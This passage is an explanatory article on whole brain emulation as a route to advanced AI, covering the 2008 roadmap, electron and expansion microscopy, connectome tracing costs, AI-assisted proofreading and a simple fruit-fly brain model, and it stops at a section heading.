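# Whole-brain scanning and brain emulation as routes to advanced artificial intelligence

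## What brain emulation is and how it could lead to advanced AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for building a computer model of a brain that matches its internal causal dynamics, as well as its behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. The usual plan is to preserve a brain, scan its structure, and turn the scan into software that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. People informally call this "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. The work is mostly neuroscience, but a working emulation of a human brain would itself be an artificial system with human abilities, and what researchers learn while trying to build one could help them build other kinds of AI.

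### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals of its own. Most neurons in the human brain signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike along its axon, a thin fibre that can branch to thousands of other cells. The branches end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next, mostly by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and think that learning and memory depend on them.

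The standard figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the number of synapses at 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Both numbers are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind the neuron count and argued that they support only a range, from 61 to 99 billion. Synapses are even harder to count, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion. The computing load of most brain models grows with the number of synapses, so this uncertainty affects estimates of the computing power emulation would need, but it does not determine whether emulation is possible.

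A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005), in *The Human Connectome*, proposed the word for the full set of connections in the human brain. According to Vogelstein (2011), in *Q&A*, Patric Hagmann coined it independently in the same year, and both uses seemed to refer to magnetic resonance imaging, which shows connections between regions but cannot pick out single cells. Narayanan Kasthuri and Jeff Lichtman soon suggested reserving the word for connections between neurons. Some people still use the coarser sense, so a claim to have mapped "the human connectome" may refer only to connections between regions. Complete maps at the level of synapses exist only for small animals such as worms and flies.

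Even a perfect connectome is a static map of which cells in a brain connect. It doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs, so an emulation also needs a model of how the brain's parts behave.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original when it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal dynamics, at a stated level of biophysical detail.

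A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so no amount of training on the diary would make the model equivalent to an emulation.

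The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who also stated it formally. Suppose that a brain has a state x(t), that a rule f updates the state under inputs I, and that a function g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, update rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if its outputs stay within a tolerance of the brain's when both start from nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's update rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The condition on F excludes models that have the wrong update rule but match the brain's outputs for a while because G was well chosen.

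Taken strictly, this definition would exclude brains. A copy of a chaotic system diverges from the original if it starts even slightly differently, and a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then do something the original didn't, as long as the original might have done it.

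Even specialists still use the term "brain simulation" loosely. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators (*How far are we from a human brain simulation*, 2026). In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, published the same year, he denied that they are. The two statements differ on whether imitating some human behaviour counts as simulating a brain. On either usage, a language model is not an emulation, because it does not have the brain's architecture.

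Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. They also rate models on several separate scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, plasticity, and neuromodulation (the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave). A model can include every neuron and still sit near the simulation end of most of these scales. They measure accuracy separately, so a model that meets their minimum conditions for an emulation may still be inaccurate.

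### Three routes from brain scanning to advanced AI

The most direct route from brain emulation to advanced AI is to run the emulation. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes emulation as a strategy for creating a kind of AI by reproducing the human brain's functions in software. The idea attracts engineers because it seems to need little theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a builder needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. If rhythms across the cortex matter for thought, a correct model of the parts will produce them, even if no one understands what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

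An emulation used as AI would not have to copy a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria for emulation start with a parts list and a complete scan. Later criteria include a "species generic" emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, and an individual emulation that keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Separate criteria cover whether the emulation can do a normally human job, whether it is conscious, and whether it is the same person as the original. The job criterion is the one that matters for AI development. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Once an emulation exists, its owners could copy it and, with enough hardware, run it faster than a biological brain.

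Brain-inspired AI is a different route that may not need a finished emulation. Researchers use brain data to work out how the brain learns or represents things, then build AI on the same principles without copying any particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of simulating the small circuits of the cortex, together with their learning rules, efficiently enough to serve as a general learning system. The Allen Institute mentions better accuracy, more efficient learning and lower energy use as possible gains. A partial map of one brain region might be enough to suggest a useful idea, so this route could produce results decades before anyone runs a human emulation, or it could yield nothing that machine-learning engineers have not already found. Writers on AI risk call the resulting systems "neuromorphic AI", which is easily confused with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work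 somewhat like neurons and synapses and can run many kinds of program.

The remaining route to advanced AI is through hardware. Emulation needs a great deal of computation, and so does machine-learned AI, which developers build by training artificial networks without copying a brain. Both would benefit from dense computing hardware, which would fit much more computation into each unit of volume, energy or cost than present chips do. Zanichelli and colleagues already compare the computing needs of a human-scale brain model with Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built for AI. Brain scanning does not itself produce denser hardware, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected the mass market to drive computing forward without help from emulation. The link to AI risk is that developers of machine-learned AI can immediately use any better hardware developed for emulation.

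### Why the route might matter for alignment

Unaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and the rest of humanity would reject. A system could be unaligned without malice if it learned a goal slightly different from the intended one and was capable enough to pursue it despite resistance.

Emulation interests people who worry about AI safety because a copied brain might keep its human motives. 80,000 Hours adds that emulations could be easier to interpret than other AI because people have so much experience understanding one another. Both arguments have weaknesses, several of which 80,000 Hours raises itself. People can be selfish and cruel, and human motives might not survive in an alien digital environment. The same research could also contribute to brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is less safe than other forms. An AI that uses some of the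 brain's principles need not have humanlike values. Humanity might also face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and later to some more capable kind of AI.

The three routes have quite different implications for risk, and a funder who supports "brain emulation" may be supporting any of them. Schons took up the subject mainly hoping to make AI safer, but has since become less certain of that motive because AI is developing so fast.

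### The 2008 roadmap

Systematic work on emulation started in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, held a workshop there for specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom's report followed in 2008. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on emulation, counts it as the field's first roadmap and plans an update. Sandberg and Bostrom regarded the report as a first draft. Emulation was still theoretical, which made it easy to make untestable claims about it, so they tried to list the assumptions that might prove false and the experiments that could test them.

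They divide the job into three requirements:

- Scanning: preparing a brain, handling it in pieces, and imaging all of it finely enough to capture what matters.
- Translation: turning the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces the cells, identifies synapses and cell types, and estimates the numbers that govern how each part behaves.
- Simulation: running the model, with sufficient memory, bandwidth and processing power, and with a simulated body and environment attached. (The word here just means running a model, whatever its fidelity.)

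Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulating the brain with a body. Recording from living brains has become a separate requirement because it is unclear how much of a neuron's function one can deduce from a scan of dead tissue. The 2008 roadmap left this question open, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still list the inference as unsolved. If a scan revealed all of a neuron's function, emulation would need far fewer recordings.

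Sandberg and Bostrom also considered which requirement would be met last. If it is computing power, increasingly complex animal emulations should appear first, giving society some warning. If it is image interpretation or the modelling of neurons, a breakthrough could take the field quickly from simple animals to humans, because large enough computers would already exist.

The biggest uncertainty in the roadmap is how much detail a copy of a brain needs. The answer depends on what physicists call scale separation. Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following every atom in it, because the atomic and large-scale dynamics run on very different scales, but they cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless there is at least one level between the atom and the whole brain below which a simplified rule can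 replace the smaller-scale detail.

They set out eleven candidate levels, adapted from a scheme by workshop participant John Fiala. The right-hand column gives their estimate of the processing speed needed to emulate a human brain in real time, in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
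| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
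| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of those complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where they sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

Models lower in the table require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. A model of every molecule would need little theory of the brain, because basic mechanics is well understood, but no computer could run it. A level 1 model might need little computing power, but building it would require knowing what each brain area computes. Work on brain-inspired AI focuses on the top few rows, and most accounts place emulation in the middle.

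In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. The poll reflects the opinions of a handful of experts, and the computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across levels 4 to 6. Nobody has decisively narrowed that range since, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the necessary level of detail a central unresolved question.

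The individual entries are also rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable". They multiply the number of parts by the operations each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. For level 4 they assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps, which gives 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the 10¹⁸ they print. With 170 trillion synapses, the same calculation gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸, close to the printed figure. A tenfold error is small compared with the ten-thousandfold difference between levels 4 and 5. The largest supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second.

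### Machine-learned AI in December 2026

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could present emulation as the better-defined project, since nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. That contrast no longer holds. Machine-learned systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends forecast AI able to do most economically valuable work in the 2030s, and that some credible forecasters expect it within one to four years. The Allen Institute, by contrast, estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

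Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that AI might arrive first. They thought this would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain, but that powerful AI could also greatly speed up the neuroscience that emulation depends on.

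## Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

The thinnest axons in a brain are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). To follow those axons and find those gaps, researchers want images in which each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, is 10 to 20 nanometres across. No instrument can image a whole living brain at that resolution, so they work on dead tissue. The steps are much the same for a fly, a mouse or a human. Researchers preserve the tissue, cut it or swell it, image it, align the images, trace the neurons, correct the errors, and label the cells.

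### Preparing and imaging the tissue

Fixation stops decay and holds the cells in place. To fix a mouse's brain, researchers anaesthetise the animal, pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through its blood vessels, and remove the brain. The fixative distorts the spaces between cells but preserves the cells well enough to trace. For electron microscopy, researchers also stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out.

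An electron microscope can resolve features much smaller than a synapse, but only at a surface or through a very thin slice. Some labs cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, collect them on tape, and image them one at a time. Others image the face of a solid block, shave off a layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and image the new face. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives the best depth resolution, but it destroys each layer it removes. Labs can image slices on tape again later.

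The fastest of these electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these microscopes sustain 100 to 200 million voxels per second, far below their burst speed of 3.6 billion, because they lose time to maintenance and sample changes. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up.

Expansion microscopy uses light instead of electrons. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate features closer together than about 250 nanometres, so researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and enlarge the tissue itself. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used this approach to trace the neurons in a block of mouse brain densely, down to single synapses, which light microscopy had not achieved before. They call their method LICONN.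 It works as follows:

1. Fix the brain with formaldehyde mixed with acrylamide, a building block of the gel, and cut it into sections 50 micrometres thick, about a thousand times thicker than a slice for electron microscopy.
2. Attach the proteins to a first gel, loosen the tissue with heat and detergent, and let it swell about fourfold in water.
3. Add antibodies that bind to any proteins of particular interest.
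4. Form a second gel that stops the first from shrinking, then a third that swells again, for a total expansion of about 16-fold.
5. Stain all the protein with a fluorescent dye and image the result on a spinning-disk confocal microscope, which many biology labs already own.

Sixteenfold expansion turns the microscope's resolution of 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth into an effective 20 and 50.

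| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Voxels of 4 × 4 × 33 nm in the largest human sample | Resolution of about 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth |
| Sustained speed | 100–200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
| Instrument | About $4 million for a 61-beam model | Standard confocal microscope |
| Molecular information | Very little | Selected proteins, in the same images as the wiring |
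| Largest traced samples | About 1 mm³ | About 0.001 mm³ |

LICONN's main advantage is the molecular information it provides. Antibodies showed directly which synapses excite the receiving cell and which inhibit it, something that electron microscopists have to infer from shape. Tavakoli and colleagues also trained software to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins from the general protein stain alone, and the software found excitatory synapses about as well as the antibodies did. That could save rounds of staining in a large project. They also labelled gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopy usually misses. However, the protein they chose forms gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of support cell, so the method has yet to show the electrical connections between neurons.

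Expansion has a shorter track record at large scale. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) note in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, and that nobody has a reliable way to cut such tissue into blocks without losing some at every cut. LICONN's developers partly addressed this problem by imaging the top of a gel, slicing off most of the imaged layer, and imaging again, so that neighbouring layers overlapped and software could join them without a gap. They did this 12 times and reached a depth of 205 micrometres, whereas a mouse brain is several millimetres deep.

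X-ray imaging is less developed than either method. It can image several cubic millimetres of tissue without slicing, and researchers have used it to resolve individual synapses in small samples. The SYNAPSE collaboration of synchrotron laboratories plans to image a whole human brain this way, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses.

### From images to a wiring diagram

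Software first lines up the images. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth, and a small shift between two of them can make the software lose the axon or follow a neighbouring one instead. Zanichelli and colleagues describe misalignment as a dominant cause of tracing errors.

The next step is segmentation, in which a program decides which voxels belong to which cell. One widely used kind of program, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it meets a membrane. The program can wrongly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Splits often show up as lengths of axon that aren't attached to a cell body. A merge may produce an obvious error, such as a neuron with two cell bodies, but it can also produce a cell that looks normal despite having some of another cell's synapses.

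Tavakoli and colleagues counted splits and merges in a software tracing of mouse hippocampus. They compared it with 99 stretches of axon and dendrite (the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input) that people had traced by hand. They tuned the software to avoid merges, and its first pass made none but left 413 splits. A second program, which joins fragments, cut the splits to 31. People then proofread the entire volume, correcting both splits and merges. One merge remained, along with 43 errors involving spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit.

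Proofreading takes most of the human labour. Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

Finally, researchers label the cells. They sort neurons into types by shape and connections, and in flies, software can also predict a neuron's main transmitter from how its synapses look. Expansion microscopy lets researchers check these labels against the proteins themselves. The labels are still quite coarse. Researchers may learn from one that a neuron releases glutamate, but not which glutamate receptors the next cell has, and those receptors help determine how strongly and quickly that cell responds.

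### What has been mapped

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after tracing every branch by hand through images of several worms. Researchers needed almost 40 more years to go from mapping the worm's 302 neurons to mapping the roughly 140,000 in an adult fruit fly's brain.

| Animal | Tissue | Neurons | Published | State of the map |
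|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | 302 | 1986 | Complete; about ten maps now exist |
| Fruit fly, female (FlyWire) | Whole brain | About 140,000 | 2024 | Complete |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | September 2026 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | About 70,000 recorded | Activity data, 2025 | Imaged; proofreading still under way in early 2026 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 2025 | About 1,700 neurons proofread by late 2025 |
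| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 2024 | 104 neurons proofread at release |

The FlyWire map was built from 21 million electron microscope images from Davi Bock's lab, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that the newer male map is the largest brain map to date. It comes entirely from a single fly (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*), and because the fly's neck was intact, researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. A preprint appeared in 2025, so some earlier surveys already include this map.

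Reconstructing the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, in line with Schons's figure for proofreading. The two adult brains are mostly alike. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, though 12% show some difference in wiring.

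Researchers have imaged and automatically segmented a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and a cubic millimetre of human brain, but they have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in each. The mouse sample is 0.2% of a mouse brain. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is less than a millionth of a human brain, yet imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

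### Scaling the microscope time from a mouse to a human

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels of 10 nanometres a side. A microscope that sustains 200 million voxels per second would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds to image it, which is about 80 years. Twenty microscopes could finish in four. A human brain, at 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times larger:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

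To finish within ten years, a project would need about 19,000 microscopes. At $4 million each, they would cost $77 billion, not including operating costs.

A 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition gives the same total, about 190,000 microscope-years, but wrongly implies that twenty microscopes have already spent four years scanning a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues offered those numbers as a projection. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, made a similar projection in 2023, which Schons summarises as 20 electron microscopes running for about five years.

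Real projects have been slower than the projection. Alexander Shapson-Coe's team needed 326 days to image the human sample, one cubic millimetre in volume, with a 61-beam microscope. Collins and colleagues calculate that at that speed, a single microscope would take 438 years to image a mouse brain and about a million years to image a human one. Shapson-Coe's team used voxels about half the size of those in the projection, which explains a factor of two in the gap. The rest comes from having fewer beams and running them less efficiently, so newer machines should close some of it.

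The calculation for expansion microscopy starts from LICONN, which imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. That is about 1.3 cubic millimetres per year of continuous use:

500 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 385 microscope-years for a mouse

1,200,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 920,000 microscope-years for a human

By this measure LICONN is nearly five times slower than the electron microscopes in the projection, but it ran on a standard microscope that nobody had optimised for speed. The same 2026 essay assumes a microscope with 56 times LICONN's voxel rate, using a light-sheet design that illuminates a whole plane of tissue at once. That would reduce the total for a human brain to about 16,000 microscope-years.

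The 56-fold figure comes from ExA-SPIM, a microscope built at the Allen Institute. Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because its voxels are too large. Even with 24-fold expansion, each would cover about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of tissue, which is probably too coarse for tracing. The essay acknowledges this and assumes that someone will combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, so its figure of 16,000 is a target for an instrument that does not exist yet.

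Imaging a whole human brain with light microscopes isn't an absurd target. Collins and colleagues estimated how long it would take using several pairings of existing light-sheet microscopes and expansion methods, and their totals range from about 11,000 to 545,000 microscope-years. The fastest pairing uses ultraviolet light to dissolve each layer of gel after imaging it. At $300,000 per microscope, $100 million would buy enough microscopes to image a human brain in 34 years, or a mouse brain in about five days. These figures assume that the tissue expands evenly, the stain stays bright, and cutting loses no tissue. Nobody has yet tested any of the pairings on a whole brain.

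Data storage looks like a smaller obstacle. With voxels 18 nanometres wide and one byte per voxel, Collins and colleagues estimate that a scan would take up 86 petabytes for a mouse brain and 206 exabytes for a human one. Keeping that data on hard disks at 2023 prices would cost about $0.9 million for the mouse and $2.3 billion for the human. Finer voxels increase the totals several times over, but compression software has shrunk electron microscope images up to 128-fold without noticeably worsening the later tracing.

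### How AI is cutting the cost of proofreading

The Wellcome report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it would cost $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons. Other estimates are higher. Zanichelli and colleagues give $400 for the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron, a large cortical cell that is among the hardest to trace, and Schons gives about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. The imaging figure may be low as well. Zanichelli and colleagues quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 per microscope-hour, which would bring 80 microscope-years to between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion. A facility that owned its microscopes and ran them day and night would presumably pay less.

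The Wellcome figures imply that proofreading a human brain would cost trillions of dollars. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human cortex sample. At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

These costs have begun to fall quickly. In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons. It generates many ways to join a neuron's fragments, and a separate network trained on thousands of human-verified reconstructions scores how much each result looks like a real neuron. This catches many of the mistakes that human reviewers would otherwise have to find. PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

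The old rate was therefore about 800 cubic micrometres per hour. If these are hours of human work, a mouse brain would have taken 625 million hours. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, that would have cost about $6.3 billion. This is close to the bottom of the Wellcome range, which suggests that both estimates cover the same work. At the new rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million. A human brain would still take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion, so a human scan would need another large improvement even if the 84-fold gain holds everywhere.

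PATHFINDER's gain may not hold everywhere, because its developers measured it on high-quality images from one type of electron microscope, and images with missing slices or poor staining are harder to trace. However, there is also evidence from other tools such as RoboEM, an earlier program that Collins and colleagues report corrected segmentation errors about as accurately as human annotators for one four-hundredth of the cost. Each correction made during proofreading is also a training example for the next model.

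E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, hopes to make most proofreading unnecessary. Its researchers use viruses to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies reveal as a kind of barcode. If a slice is missing or an axon becomes too thin to follow, researchers can use the barcode to find the same neuron on the other side of the gap. Getting barcodes into every cell is difficult because even good viruses delivered through the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of the cells in a brain. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death.

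Schons thinks these advances, together with expansion microscopy, could lead to a complete mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the "low hundreds of millions". He multiplies the mouse cost by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human connectome. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so even on his assumptions the human connectome could cost twice as much.

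### What a scan can get wrong

Some tracing errors matter much more than others. Losing a spine removes one synapse, but a merge near a cell body can give a neuron thousands of another neuron's connections. Human tracers make these mistakes too. Tavakoli and colleagues asked two people to follow 37 stretches of axon through LICONN images, and checked their tracing against a fluorescent marker that the tracers could not see. They made one error in 0.88 millimetres of axon. That is a good result for such a short distance, but some axons in the human brain are many centimetres long. A project can estimate its error rate by hand-checking a random sample of neurons, and should report merges and splits separately, since a single accuracy score can hide a few very damaging merges.

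Missing molecular data is harder to notice, because the wiring diagram looks complete without it. Electron microscope images don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a neuron uses, so researchers may not notice the gap until a model built from the map behaves wrongly. Researchers using expansion microscopy have labelled about 20 proteins in the same tissue. Nobody knows whether that is enough, and Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular labels.

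If the labels turn out to be insufficient, the missing information may be impossible to recover. A lab can re-image slices that it kept on tape, but it cannot recover a layer that an ion beam has removed or a protein that fixation or heat has damaged, and it cannot record that brain's activity again. Anyone planning a human scan would therefore want to complete the entire procedure in mice, including building a working model, probably several times, before deciding which molecules to label. A failed scan would waste money and time, and if the goal was to emulate a particular person, it would also destroy the only brain that could be used.

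### Living brains and recordings of activity

Every method that reaches synaptic resolution would kill a living brain. Electron microscopy needs thin slices or exposed surfaces, and expansion needs heat and detergent. X-rays pass through tissue, but a dose high enough to show a synapse would cause severe radiation damage. Visible light does less damage, but brain tissue scatters it, so microscopes can show individual cells only near the surface, and even there a synapse is close to the limit of what light can resolve. Magnetic resonance imaging can safely scan the whole brain, but only at a resolution of around a millimetre, and one cubic millimetre of the human cortex sample contained about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses.

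Researchers still need living brains, because they have to supplement a static map with recordings of activity. They either implant electrodes, which can pick out individual spikes from up to a few thousand neurons, or engineer neurons to glow when active and film them. Filming has covered about a million neurons in mouse cortex, around 1% of the brain, though usually too slowly to separate individual spikes. It has covered about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in *C. elegans*. Nobody has recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

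Recording neurons' activity is often not enough to show which neurons drive which. If two neurons fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Researchers can distinguish these cases with optogenetics. They make chosen neurons sensitive to light, use light to switch them on or off, and record how other neurons respond.

The most useful data come from recording an animal's neural activity and then scanning the same brain. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google did this with a zebrafish larva, recording about 70,000 neurons during behavioural tasks before imaging the brain with electron microscopes. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to complete the connectome in 2026. Researchers could use such paired data to train software to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. A human emulation would depend heavily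 on that inference, because no current technology can record every neuron in a human brain.

A more speculative proposal is to scan brains with nanoscale machines. In one version, which Sandberg and Bostrom discussed in their 2008 roadmap, the machines would take a frozen brain apart molecule by molecule and record each molecule's position. In another, they would move through a living brain and map it without destroying it. Either would probably require atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines assemble products from small molecules. Nobody has built a machine that could do either kind of scan or published a detailed design for one. Machines in a living brain would also have to transmit their data through tissue without overheating the brain, and even a bare list of 170 trillion synapses, at ten bytes each, would take up 1.7 petabytes. There is no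 experimental evidence for estimating a cost or a date, so plans for brain scanning should not count on this approach.

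## Turning a wiring diagram into a running model

A computer can store a connectome as a matrix in which the entry in row i and column j is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The matrix leaves out much of what a running model needs:

- Synaptic strength. Two synapses that look alike can pass very different currents.
- Delays. Signals take time to travel along an axon and cross a synapse, and their order of arrival can decide whether the next cell fires.
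- Electrical properties. Neurons differ in their firing thresholds, in their ion channels and in how quickly their voltage leaks away. Some never spike at all and release transmitter in graded amounts.
- Chemical signals that act widely. Neuropeptides, and modulators such as dopamine, drift beyond the synapse and can affect cells that the matrix shows as unconnected.
- Plasticity. The matrix records the synapses at the moment of death, with no rule for how they would have changed.

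The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault therefore calls the matrix a "partial, but important set of constraints" (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Modellers can guess the missing values, train a network to find them, fit them to recordings, or try to measure them.

### One set of values for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made about the simplest guess possible. They took 127,400 neurons from an early release of the FlyWire map of the fruit fly's brain and treated every one as the same integrate-and-fire neuron, a simplified cell that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Two equations govern each neuron:

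dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from its synapses, also in millivolts. When an upstream neuron spikes, g jumps by the weight of the connection after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, then decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows g more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

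The weight w of a connection is a simple product:

w = W × s × n

The number of synapses, n, comes from the connectome. The sign s is +1 if the upstream neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits, which Shiu and colleagues took from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter. The constant W is 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the brain. It was the only number they tuned, and they took the rest from earlier fly experiments and models. They chose W so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, to roughly 80% of its maximum firing rate.

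These values determine how many inputs a neuron needs before it fires. The gap between rest and threshold is 7 millivolts, and 7 divided by 0.275 is about 26, but 26 simultaneous inputs would not be nearly enough. Each spike adds its weight to g, and g has mostly faded by the time the slower voltage responds. For one spike through one excitatory synapse, with t in milliseconds, the equations give:

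v(t) − V_rest = (0.275 / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage change from one excitatory input peaks at 0.043 millivolts after about 9 milliseconds, so a resting neuron needs about 162 simultaneous excitatory inputs to reach threshold. The model has roughly 50 million synapses, or nearly 400 per neuron, so 162 is about 40% of an average neuron's inputs.

Steady input adds up over time, so fewer synapses can bring a neuron to threshold. The average drive is the number of synapses multiplied by W, τ and the firing rate. If the upstream neurons each fire 100 times a second, 51 synapses are enough to hold the voltage at threshold.

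### Feeding and grooming in the fly model

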